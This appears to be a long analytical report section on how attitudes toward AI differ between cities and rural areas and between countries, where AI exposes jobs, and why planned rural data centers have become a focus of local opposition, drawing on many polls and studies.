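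Britain probably has an urban-rural gap in concern about AI that regional averages don't show. *UK Compass* describes concern as broadly similar across the country, which resembles the American pattern of a trust gap alongside shared worries, but it compares regions, and every region outside London mixes cities with countryside. Nationally, 69% were concerned, 19% excited and about 12% neither. If the share who were neither is the same everywhere, concern would be about 58% in large urban areas and 74% in rural ones.

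In Britain, people who use AI regularly tend to be more enthusiastic about it. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, analyzed a poll of 3,727 adults by Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favors faster adoption. Among weekly AI users, 26% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Weekly users remained about 20% more likely to see AI as an opportunity after the researchers controlled for a range of demographic factors. Lower AI use in rural areas could therefore explain some of the lower enthusiasm there. But Gilbert and Zandermann describe trust and use as reinforcing each other, and a single poll can't show which comes first.

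People in Britain agree much more about rules. In the *UK Compass* survey, 85% said the country needs stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines for industry. An earlier tracking survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that British support for regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25. *UK Compass* presents its 85% as a continuation of that trend, but the surveys worded their questions differently, which may explain part of the rise to 85%.

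They also say that the demand for rules holds among voters leaving the governing Labour Party, whether for the Greens on the left or Reform UK on the populist right. However, their breakdown by voting intention is for a related question about reining in the power of billionaires, which 90% of Green voters, 62% of Labour voters, 55% of Reform voters and 47% of Conservatives supported. That question measures suspicion of concentrated wealth, which someone could hold without wanting any particular AI law.

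Parties give special attention to marginal constituencies, the seats that change hands most easily. *UK Compass* defines them as seats won by under 3 points in 2024. Voters there were more protective than voters in safe seats, by 11 points on children's use of AI and by 8 on dependence on American technology. The difference on regulating AI was 3 points. The marginal sample had only about 400 people, so probably only the largest of these gaps is more than chance. Marginal seats also aren't the same as rural seats, so these results are better evidence of where AI might matter in an election than of attitudes in the countryside.

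The researchers also argue that distrust of government determines which party worried voters choose, with Reform attracting them where distrust is high and the Greens where it is low. Their regional figures support this only weakly. In the East Midlands, 64% had no trust at all in the government to control AI, and Reform gained 11 points. In Scotland, the figure was 51%, close to the national 48%, but Reform gained 21 points.

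### National differences

Attitudes to AI differ far more between countries than between cities and villages. In Pew's 2025 survey, as Economics Observatory summarizes it, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. The more excited group outnumbered the more concerned group only in Israel and South Korea, but people in India and Nigeria were also among the least worried. Ipsos polling found that people in every country with income per person below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in rich countries were the most cautious, with Singapore the main exception.

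Within countries, better-off people are more positive about AI than poorer people. Among Europeans who rarely struggle with bills, 66% were positive about robots and AI at work, against 48% of those who struggle most of the time. City residents are also more positive than villagers. Poorer EU countries are not consistently more positive than richer ones either. In Denmark, one of the richest, 86% were positive about AI at work, against 48% in Greece and Portugal.

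Economics Observatory relays three possible explanations for the pattern between countries. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernize without displacing existing workers, people in richer countries may know more about the dangers, and richer countries have more office work, which generative AI can now do. The last two fit badly with the evidence within countries. If knowing about AI or having an exposed job generally made people gloomier about it, people in cities should be gloomier than people in villages. Perhaps national politics and news coverage shape a country's overall attitude, while personal circumstances explain the differences among its people, but these polls don't test that.

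India shows how hard it is to compare the two kinds of gap. Ipsos describes its Indian sample as a large subset of the urban population, so the optimism it reports is that of urban Indians. Pew interviews Indians face to face, in villages as well as cities, and also found little worry. But people in poorer countries told Pew that they had heard much less about AI, so some of this lack of worry may come from unfamiliarity.

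CNNIC, China's national internet registry, reported that 83.3% of urban residents and 66.5% of rural residents had internet access at the end of 2023. If half of the people online in each group used AI, 42% of urban residents and 33% of rural residents would use it, a gap of more than 8 points even if connected people in both groups had identical attitudes. Access can explain much less of the urban-rural gap in AI use in the United States, where most rural people are online.

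### Why online polls miss rural people

Most international polls on AI recruit people online. *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, reports that 85% of urban and 58% of rural people worldwide use the internet. In low-income countries, 14% of rural people are online, a little over a third of the urban share, which implies an urban share of around 40%.

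In a low-income country where 60% of people live in rural areas, about 16 urban and 8 rural residents out of every hundred people would be online, so a perfectly random sample of internet users would be only a third rural. Pollsters can give rural respondents extra weight to match the census, but they can't recover the views of the 86% of rural people who are offline. Those people are probably older and poorer than their connected neighbors and have had less chance to try AI.

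The problem is smaller in rich countries because almost everyone is online, but panels still tend to attract people who are comfortable with technology. Weighting may not help, because pollsters often don't weight by type of place. *UK Compass*, for example, weighted by age, gender, region, ethnicity and education, so a shortage of villagers within a region could go uncorrected.

Reaching too few rural people barely affects a rich country's national average. If a fifth of the population is rural and 14% of them are excited about AI, compared with 20% of everyone else, the true average is 18.8%. A poll in which only a tenth of respondents were rural would give 19.4%. The rural figure itself is affected more, because it is based on fewer people and they are unusually well connected to the internet. An urban–rural gap from an online panel is therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

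British officials have tried to reach people whom online surveys miss. Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI* describes the third wave of the government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI, which added 200 interviews with digitally excluded adults to a sample of 4,000. DSIT, the government's technology department, also runs a survey on science and technology that people can answer on paper. Two hundred interviews are enough to show whether digitally excluded people differ from everyone else, but far too few to compare those in villages with those in cities.

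### What is general and what is American

Lower enthusiasm for AI outside cities seems widespread, at least in rich countries. Demand for rules on AI also seems widespread, and is shared by most of the groups that disagree about AI itself. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, which discusses a 2026 survey of nine countries, reports that people use AI, see its benefits and want it regulated rather than banned.

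Pessimism as deep as America's is less common, but Britain shares it. In the same survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know. Distrust of government shows a similar pattern. In Stanford HAI's comparison of countries, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI, and 80% of people in the *UK Compass* survey distrusted the British government's ability to control AI.

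Rural Europeans' distrust may extend to the institutions that would make AI rules. The Brussels Times' *Trust in EU increases but gaps widen between cities and rural areas* reports that 48% of rural residents trust the EU, compared with 60% of city residents, but that rural people trust local and regional authorities about as much as city people do. The United States has a similar problem, since its federal government is also far from most of the places it governs.

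The relationship between party and place looks more specifically American. In the United States, party and place now push attitudes to AI in opposite directions, while in Britain party and wariness of AI align. *UK Compass* identifies a mostly older group, about a quarter of adults, of whom 31% have used AI and 83% are concerned about it. Reform is the group's most popular party, at 40%. A British populist can campaign against AI companies and the government at once, while an American Republican who does so has to criticize a president of the same party.

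## Which places gain from AI, and which bear its costs?

Most of the jobs that AI can do are in cities and well-off suburbs, while developers plan to build most new data centers in the countryside. A place can gain or lose from AI in at least four ways. AI may change or replace local jobs, make local workers more productive and better paid, bring in companies and investment, or use up local land, power and water. Each effect is distributed differently, so a county can do well on one and badly on another.

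### Jobs that AI can do

AI exposure is how much of the work in a job or place current AI systems can do or already do. Researchers begin with a score for each occupation. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual kinds. A potential score reflects how many of an occupation's tasks a chatbot could help someone finish in half the time or less. An observed score reflects how often people actually use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those tasks. Potential scores cover every occupation but don't show whether anyone is using AI for the work. Observed scores measure actual use, but only among Claude's users, who are disproportionately in technology jobs. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, while truck drivers and nursing assistants are not.

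Researchers calculate a place's exposure by multiplying each occupation's share of local jobs by its AI exposure score and adding up the results. Suppose 30% of a county's workers have office jobs scored 0.30, and the other 70% have jobs scored 0.05. The county's exposure is (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.125. If 12% of workers have office jobs instead, the exposure is (0.12 × 0.30) + (0.88 × 0.05) = 0.080.

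The whole difference comes from the mix of jobs, because the method gives an accountant in a small town the same score as one in Manhattan. Rural people use AI less, so the actual gap in how much of people's work AI does today is probably wider than these scores imply.

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) calculates AI exposure for US counties using scores based on Claude. The scores give double weight to uses in which people hand over a whole task rather than work on it with the model. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, although Democrats carried only about one county in seven nationwide. The 62, which include Manhattan, San Francisco and King County (Seattle), hold 75% of the 100 counties' population, so on average they have nearly twice as many people as the 38 Republican ones.

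Exposure to AI is 13% to 17% in states such as Massachusetts, New York and California, and 10% to 11% in Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota and Nevada. Three of those four least exposed states are very rural. Nevada, which ranks last, is one of the most urban states, but many of its people work in hotels and casinos. Exposure is higher where more people do office work, which is mostly in cities.

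The differences are also smaller than they look on a colored map, since the most exposed state scores less than twice as high as the least exposed. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site Indeed, scores metropolitan areas by the skills in their job ads. The scores run from about 40 to 60 but average 44, so most metropolitan areas must sit near the bottom of the range, with a few technology centers well above them.

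A job can score high on exposure because AI will replace the worker or because it will make the worker more productive, so exposure scores don't predict job loss. Muro and colleagues also warn that the link between exposure and voting comes from where people work and what skills they have, not from ideology.

### Job losses so far

Nationally, the clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no widespread displacement across the economy.

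Evidence by place is scarcer, and the best comes from California, where Hyman and colleagues tracked new claims for unemployment insurance. Statewide, the occupations most exposed to AI accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, a rise that is not statistically significant. But in the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and were still elevated in May 2026.

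AI may not be the cause, or not the only one. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and unemployment claims in the Bay Area had begun to shift toward exposed jobs several months before ChatGPT's release. The pandemic explains the 2023 peak better than it explains why claims were still high three years later, so I would be surprised if AI had nothing to do with it. The researchers also checked that AI layoffs would show up in their data. At six employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI, claims spiked in the week of the layoffs, mostly from highly exposed workers.

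Local unemployment rates don't yet track exposure to AI. Between June 2025 and June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in San Jose and from 4.6% to 4.2% in San Francisco, but rose from 4.7% to 5.0% in Seattle. The rate can fall even as layoffs rise if people find new work quickly, move away or stop looking. *Unemployment Woes Spreading Across Urban and Rural America* (Chinni, 2026) found that unemployment rose in 12 of the American Communities Project's 15 county types in the year to January 2026. A rise that broad, in both rural and urban places, is hard to attribute to AI.

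### Exposed workers outside the big cities

The workers most exposed to AI are often relatively well able to cope with losing their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) rates occupations on their workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local population density. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million work in occupations that rate above the median. Many of them are software developers, lawyers and financial managers.

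Another 6.1 million workers are in occupations that combine high exposure to AI with a very low ability to adapt. Most have clerical or administrative jobs, and 86% are women. They make up 2.4% to 6.9% of workers in each metropolitan area. The share is highest in small metropolitan areas, especially college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, and Springfield, Illinois.

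This is in effect a map of clerical jobs, because the study rates occupations rather than people. A secretary in Laramie gets the same adaptability rating as one in Chicago, who can apply to far more employers. The study therefore probably understates how hard a layoff would be in a small town.

Clerical work may already be shrinking. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government considers exposed to AI, which account for about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Losses were largest among customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople. If this continues, places like Frankfort could lose more from AI than their small share of the technology industry would suggest.

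### Productivity and pay

The gains from using AI probably appear first in the same cities where jobs are at risk. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found, from a Census Bureau survey, that 18% of US firms were using AI in at least one part of their business around the end of 2025. The share was 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, which tend to have their offices in big cities. Firms that used AI more widely also performed better, though this may be because well-run firms adopt new tools sooner. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

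Anthropic publishes figures on Claude use by state. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) divided each state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Washington, D.C., scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78. Anthropic (2026) found that the five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24% of the total in February 2026, down from 30% six months earlier. If use per person were equal across states, their share would be about 10%. Anthropic had expected states to reach roughly equal use in two to five years, but now estimates five to nine.

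States can become more equal while the gap between cities and the countryside grows. If Minneapolis catches up with San Francisco, for example, Minnesota moves closer to California, but rural Minnesota falls further behind Minneapolis.

The delay could matter if people get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic found that the share of successful conversations was about 4 percentage points higher for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users, after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. But Claude judged which conversations were successful, and people who got little out of it had presumably stopped using it, which makes the remaining long-time users look more skilled.

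These studies measure AI use, but none measures whether wages have grown faster in the places that use it most, so any map of AI's effect on pay is still a guess.

### Companies and investment

The AI industry is far more geographically concentrated than AI use. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) reports that the Bay Area had 13% of US AI job postings and about 2% of the population. Brookings scored 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, research and business adoption, and put only San Francisco and San Jose in its top group. Another 28 areas were strong on all three counts, while 43 lagged on several. Brookings also found that AI activity was beginning to spread to more cities, but only modestly.

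*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) points to a reason the lead could persist. Firms hired a clearly larger share of their staff for generative AI work in San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle than in other large cities. Within firms, remote work increased adoption of generative AI, and the effect was about as large when the study excluded those three cities. Most jobs that people can do remotely are in metropolitan areas, so this effect would favor cities in general, not just the technology centers.

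The Bay Area has the largest share of the AI industry and the strongest signs of layoffs in jobs exposed to AI. Its residents may dislike this combination, but they can fall back on other nearby employers and a large tax base.

### Where the data centers are going

Most existing U.S. data centers are urban, but two thirds of planned ones are rural, according to *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew count by Seets and Radde (2026). The count covers a little over 3,000 data centers operating in February 2026 and more than 1,500 in development. Nearly two in five planned data centers are in counties that don't have one yet.

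Three-quarters of them are in the South and Midwest. Virginia has the most planned, with 287 in addition to 398 already operating, followed by Texas with 170 and Georgia with 141. New York has 148 operating but only 6 planned.

Most data centers would still be urban even if developers built every planned one. Rural areas have roughly 400 now and would gain about 1,000, bringing their share to around 31%. Some planned projects are only land that a developer is holding, so the rural share may end up lower.

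However, counting data centers understates the rural burden because the new ones are much bigger. White and colleagues cite an industry estimate that a data center built for AI needs 500 to 800 acres, or about a square mile, and add that developers often build rural ones on farmland. Few people live close to the new sites. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and the planned ones would add only another 4%.

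### Jobs and taxes

Developers choose places with cheap land, good power connections and often a growing economy, so a county with a data center may do well for unrelated reasons. To account for this, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compare places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it, in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. In the decade after a first large data center opened, local employment in data processing rose by 56%. In a typical county, that comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs, counting gains in telecommunications. Wages didn't change. The comparison group has only 52 canceled projects, and some developers may have canceled because the local economy was weakening, which would make data centers look better than they are.

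*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design, which estimates a local shock by combining a place's earlier characteristics with trends elsewhere. The revised version combines a US county's suitability for data centers with the growth of large data centers in other countries. A county is more suitable if its terrain made long-distance fiber-optic cables cheap to lay and if it is close to a point where buildings can connect to them. Neither suitability nor foreign growth depends on how well a particular county was doing, so if suitable counties pulled ahead only after the boom began, data centers are a plausible reason.

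Alvarez and colleagues found lasting gains in employment and the number of businesses, and a boost to construction that was strongest early on. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, the estimated effect on construction jobs was more than eight times as large for 1995–2005 as for 1995–2020. Total wages in a county rose by 5.9% for each unit of growth on the paper's logarithmic scale of data center revenue, but the number of tax returns also rose, so pay per return barely changed. This agrees with Bahar and Wright's finding.

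The effect sizes in the first version call for some caution because it relied partly on where college-educated city residents lived in 1980, and those places could have boomed after 1995 without any data centers. The revised version dropped that measure, and the main findings still held.

Neither study provides much evidence about the rural campuses that developers are planning now, because the data in both come mostly from a time when data centers were smaller and nearly always urban. In a county with 5,000 workers, 150 new jobs would be 3% of all employment, a much bigger boost than in a suburb, but people from elsewhere might take many of them.

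Tax revenue can be a larger benefit than jobs. White and colleagues report that Illinois's 115 data centers, most of them around Chicago, directly employed almost 10,000 people in 2024 and generated $127 million for local governments. That averages around 85 jobs and $1.1 million in local revenue per data center. A single campus that a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft builds for its own use can become one of a county's largest taxpayers.

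States often give some of this revenue away. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost it an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. According to Bahar and Wright, state incentives equal only about 2% of construction spending in counties with the big technology companies' own campuses, and the companies choose sites for their power, land and fiber connections. If they are right, states are paying for many projects they would have gotten anyway. The host community can still gain, since the state loses the sales tax while the county collects the property tax.

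How much a county collects also depends on how well it bargains. White and colleagues note that many rural communities have volunteer mayors or part-time officials, who negotiate with companies that have specialized lawyers, engineers and financial analysts.

### House prices

Most research finds that house prices rise in counties that get data centers. Alvarez and colleagues found sustained increases in both versions of their paper, and Bahar and Wright put the rise at 2% to 5%. Higher prices help homeowners and hurt renters and first-time buyers.

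Evidence on home prices near data centers is mixed. The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) describes a nationwide study in which prices fell by 6.8% near very large data centers when they opened, an effect that faded beyond about 14 kilometers. Other large data centers had little effect. Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports that homes closer to data centers sold for more in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them.

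These results could all be true, because new jobs and tax revenue may push up home prices across a county while noise and power lines push them down next to the site. Northern Virginia is an expensive suburb of Washington, so it isn't a good guide to what would happen in a farm county. For the country as a whole the effect is negligible, since Pro Builder's *Data Centers Have a Mixed Impact on the Housing Market* reports that 92% of counties have no mapped data center.

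### Electricity bills

Whether data centers raise other people's electricity bills is the most disputed question, and there is serious evidence on both sides. The argument that they lower bills is that they spread a utility's fixed costs over more sales. If a utility has to recover $100 million a year for its power plants and lines and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility doesn't have to build anything, that charge falls to 8 cents for everyone.

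A working paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded largely by utilities, suggests that data centers have been making electricity cheaper. It found that average retail prices fell by 3.5% for every doubling of data center capacity between 2015 and 2024 (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*).

A data center raises the cost of power instead of lowering it when the grid runs short. If the utility in the example has to spend another $50 million a year to serve the data center, the cost rises to 12 cents. If it spends the money and the data center never opens, the cost is 15 cents. Asa Watten, who co-wrote the paper, told Rogelberg that overbuilding for demand that never arrives could raise prices in a way that hadn't happened before.

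Recent figures from PJM, the grid operator that serves 65 million people in 13 states, suggest that the shortage has reached at least one region. Bahar and Wright report that the cost of supplying its power rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, and they attribute nearly two-thirds of the rise to data centers. The data centers' share is about $8 billion, or a little over $120 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. In July 2026 PJM projected that consumers' costs would rise by a further $6.3 billion over three years, mostly because of data centers.

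Other popular evidence that data centers raise household electricity prices is weaker. Residential rates rose by about 32% nationally between July 2020 and July 2025, but consumer prices in general rose by about a quarter over the same period. Residential prices rose by more than 13% in the past year in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, but that increase could have several causes.

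Alvarez and colleagues also found that data centers raise electricity prices, and that the effect emerges late. In the first version of their paper, the effect vanished when they compared counties only with others in the same state. The original result may have come from unrelated differences between states. But the same-state comparison could also miss a real effect, because utilities usually charge the same rates over a wide area, so customers in a county without a data center may pay just as much extra as those in a neighboring county that has one.

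The evidence suggests that data centers probably held electricity prices down while the grid had spare capacity, and are now pushing them up where it doesn't. The institute's data end in 2024, before PJM's higher costs reached customers, so the two sets of findings don't really conflict.

Who pays for data centers' electricity demand depends more on state rules than on distance from the site. White and colleagues explain that in a regulated state like Virginia, utilities can, if regulators approve, recover the cost of new plants and lines from all customers or from particular ones. In a partly deregulated state like Illinois, data centers can raise prices in the wholesale market that supplies everyone. A Chicago household can therefore end up paying more for electricity because of a data center built on distant farmland.

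City and country therefore share the cost of higher bills, while the risk to jobs is mainly urban and the physical burden of new data centers is increasingly rural. Most people who host the next data centers will do work that AI barely affects, and so far they have little to gain from using it, so what they get in return depends almost entirely on the deal their county strikes.

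## Why have data centers become the main point of local conflict?

Data centers are the one part of the AI industry that usually needs local permission. A company can train a model or release a chatbot without it, but to build a large data center it typically needs zoning and site plan approval, which local officials can refuse. People who are unhappy about electricity bills, the landscape or AI itself can therefore oppose a project through the approval process, and over the past year many have started to.

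### How fast support fell

Support fell most steeply in the polls that Embold Research runs for Heatmap Pro, a data service from the climate news site Heatmap. In the summer of 2025, 43% of Americans supported an AI data center in their area and 42% opposed one, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. A year later, 75% opposed one, and 61% were strongly opposed. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and 75 points among Democrats. The August 2026 poll reached 2,045 registered voters by text message, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

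How much opposition pollsters find depends a lot on how they ask. In the same week, Public First polled 2,007 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports only 46% opposed and 26% in support. The spring polls differed just as much, with 71% opposed in Gallup's March survey and 49% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February–March survey.

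Most of the difference between the spring polls comes from how many respondents took neither side. About 30% took neither side in the Annenberg survey, while nearly everyone in Gallup's took one. Among people who took a side, opposition was similar, at 70% in the Annenberg survey and about 74% in Gallup's. The same calculation gives 64% for the ITIF poll, which is still lower, perhaps because people rated data centers in a list that also included housing, roads and shopping malls.

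Trends within a single series are therefore more reliable than any one headline figure. Opposition rose 33 points in a year in Heatmap's series, and from 49% to 61% in about four months in Annenberg's.

### Opposition rose while views of AI stood still

Annenberg interviewed 1,320 adults for its second wave in June and July 2026. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 39%, statistically the same as the 42% in spring, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. The jump in opposition to data centers was the largest change on any AI question between the two surveys.

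So the growth in opposition to data centers was not due to the public turning against AI. Heavy users of AI, who are less pessimistic about it, were nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60%) as people who never used it (64%).

Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that ITIF and Public First found significant jumps between January and July in the share of people who think data centers raise electricity bills, use up water and harm the planet.

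There is also decent evidence that people object to data centers because of AI. In an ITIF poll, supporters of building more data centers in America outnumbered opponents by 18 points when the centers were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage. When they were for training AI models, opponents led by 2 points. Seb Wride of Public First concludes that developers are directly exposed to an argument about how fast to move on AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that led University of Virginia researchers to a similar view. People seemed to judge a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant on its own pros and cons, but to judge a data center by what they thought of the AI industry.

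*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that opposition to a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the proposal came with AI safety rules. This result fits too, although people may respond well to almost any concession in a hypothetical question.

These findings are compatible with Annenberg's if dislike of AI explains part of the level of opposition but little of the recent rise. Another possibility is that people who already disliked AI in February, but had never thought about data centers, connected the two by July without liking AI any less. Annenberg's results suggest this is a minor factor but don't rule it out. If people opposed data centers because they disliked AI, non-users should be far more opposed than heavy users, but the difference was only 4 points.

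Before 2026, attitudes to data centers seemed much closer to attitudes to ordinary industry. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) summarizes a November 2025 YouGov survey in which 1,000 people rated projects in their area from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, car factories 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses 0.61. Converting ITIF's August 2026 figures to roughly the same scale gives about 0.60 for a warehouse and 0.40 for a data center. The conversion ignores how strongly people feel, but it suggests that support for data centers has fallen while support for warehouses has barely changed. Nuclear plants are now more welcome than data centers. Gallup found that 53% of people oppose having a nuclear plant nearby, and opposition has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

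Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the YouGov survey, also found that whether people thought a data center would improve quality of life in their community predicted their support nearly three times as strongly as anything else. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than those who expected higher ones, but about half of that difference disappeared once he accounted for their other beliefs.

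This may be why technical reassurance has so little effect. For *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026), Ransi Clark and Alex Halsey of Caltech surveyed 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. All respondents read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month. A random third also read that seven golf courses use about as much, and another third read a comparison for electricity. More than 60% were opposed, with or without a comparison.

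### Rural areas joined late

Opposition to data centers is not especially rural. The Gallup and Heatmap polls found it in both urban and rural areas. White and colleagues, however, found that rural residents were more worried about electricity costs and farmland, but not more worried about water.

Both results can hold because a person needs only one reason to oppose a data center, and that reason can differ between places. For example, 70 of every 100 people might oppose a data center in both a city and a rural county. In the city, 30 might object mainly because of water, 20 because of their bills and 20 for other reasons. In the county, 20 might object mainly because of water, 35 because of their bills and 15 because of farmland. A poll would then find equal opposition to the data center in both places but a 15-point gap in objections about bills. The worry question also covered AI's effects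 in general, so respondents could worry about electricity prices even if no data center was planned nearby.

Polling on data centers goes back further in Virginia, and it suggests that the lack of a gap is recent. In 2023, *The Washington Post* and George Mason University's Schar School found that 79% of people in the mostly rural west of the state would be comfortable with a data center in their community, compared with 58% in the outer suburbs of Washington. In December 2025, the VCU Wilder School, a public policy school in Richmond, found that support for more data centers was still higher in the west (52%) than in Northern Virginia (40%).

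Support for a data center tax break then fell in western Virginia, from 68% in 2023 to 31% in mid-2026, while opposition rose from 25% to 64%, according to polls compared by Cardinal News (2026), a news site that covers the region. The two polls worded the question differently and may have drawn the region's borders differently, but a change this large is hard to attribute to wording. A person can also oppose the tax break without opposing data centers themselves. Republicans were nearly evenly split on the tax break earlier in 2026, but 69% opposed it by the summer.

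Loss of farmland can't fully explain the conflict, because residents of Botetourt County, in western Virginia, are fighting a Google project in a business park that the county set aside in the 1990s.

The regional differences are a little clearer than the urban–rural ones. In Gallup's poll, opposition was almost as high in the South (75%) as in the Midwest, while the East (68%) was closer to the West. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* counts more than 750 planned data centers in the South and 419 in the Midwest, the two most opposed regions.

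However, Pew Research Center found that living near an existing or planned data center barely affects people's views, Axios reports. Many people don't notice nearby data centers. In a poll reported by Fortune (2026), only 23% thought there might be one near their home, far fewer than live within five miles of one. If planned construction does raise opposition across a region, it probably does so more through news and local campaigns than through noise or traffic. Clark and Halsey found little regional difference in late 2025, so the regional gap may also be new or partly due to chance.

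### Three townships in Michigan

Saline Township's elected board voted down a data center for OpenAI and Oracle, then settled the developer's lawsuit, but residents kept fighting the project. In December 2025, when news reports put its cost at $7 billion, they rallied against building on local farmland. By July 2026 the estimate was above $43 billion, and the township was about to vote on a 12-year tax abatement for Oracle (Braddock, 2026, *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*). The newer figure may include the computers as well as the buildings, but anyone who considered the deal in 2025 did so with a cost estimate about a sixth as large.

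The project now costs more than $14 million per resident, about as much as the settlement secured in benefits for the entire township. Host communities share in an investment of this size mainly through property tax, so a tax abatement means negotiating again over what the community receives. The site also became a campaign stop in October, when John James, the Republican candidate for governor, spoke outside it (Jackson, 2026, *Governor’s race hits Saline Township, site of massive data center project*).

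Voters in Augusta Township, in the same county, rejected a rezoning for a data center in August 2026, in the kind of referendum that Saline's critics wanted. But rejecting one rezoning doesn't prevent another developer from proposing a data center. By December, the company developing Google's data center in Van Buren Township was exploring a project in Augusta, according to *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026).

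In Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, the planning commission approved the site plan for Google's 1-gigawatt data center in October. *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) calls this the last major permitting hurdle. ("Hyperscale" is the industry's word for the very largest data centers.) A lawsuit settled the matter in Saline, a referendum in Augusta and a planning commission in Van Buren, and only the referendum went against the developer. The land and the companies also differ among the three townships, so the different outcomes can't be attributed to the procedure alone.

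Residents elsewhere often complain that they find out about projects too late. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, has published advice for its towns on how to recognize a data center application, because developers may describe the project only as light industry or a technology park. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, recommend such guidelines as a starting point for places that have paused construction and must now decide what to ask for.

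### Local and state moratoriums

US communities passed more than 300 data center bans and moratoriums from 2023 through June 2026, most of them in 2026 and concentrated in the Midwest and South, according to Chang (2026) in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. In August, NationofChange reported that more than 530 counties and towns had restrictions or bans. KGTV's October figure was nearly 500 (*Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). The total probably hasn't fallen since August, since some counts appear to include zoning restrictions that stop short of a pause and others don't.

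Both urban and rural places have adopted these measures. Clark and Halsey list moratoriums in heavily Democratic urban counties, such as DeKalb County, Georgia, and in heavily Republican rural ones, such as Starke County, Indiana. Thomae (2026), in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*, reports that the places blocking new data centers in North Carolina range from Charlotte to the small town of Boiling Spring Lakes. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums and bans that California communities passed or proposed between June and October. One of the state's earliest fights was in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 less than ten miles from downtown Los Angeles. Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, reports that early results in June pointed to an easy win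 for a permanent ban.

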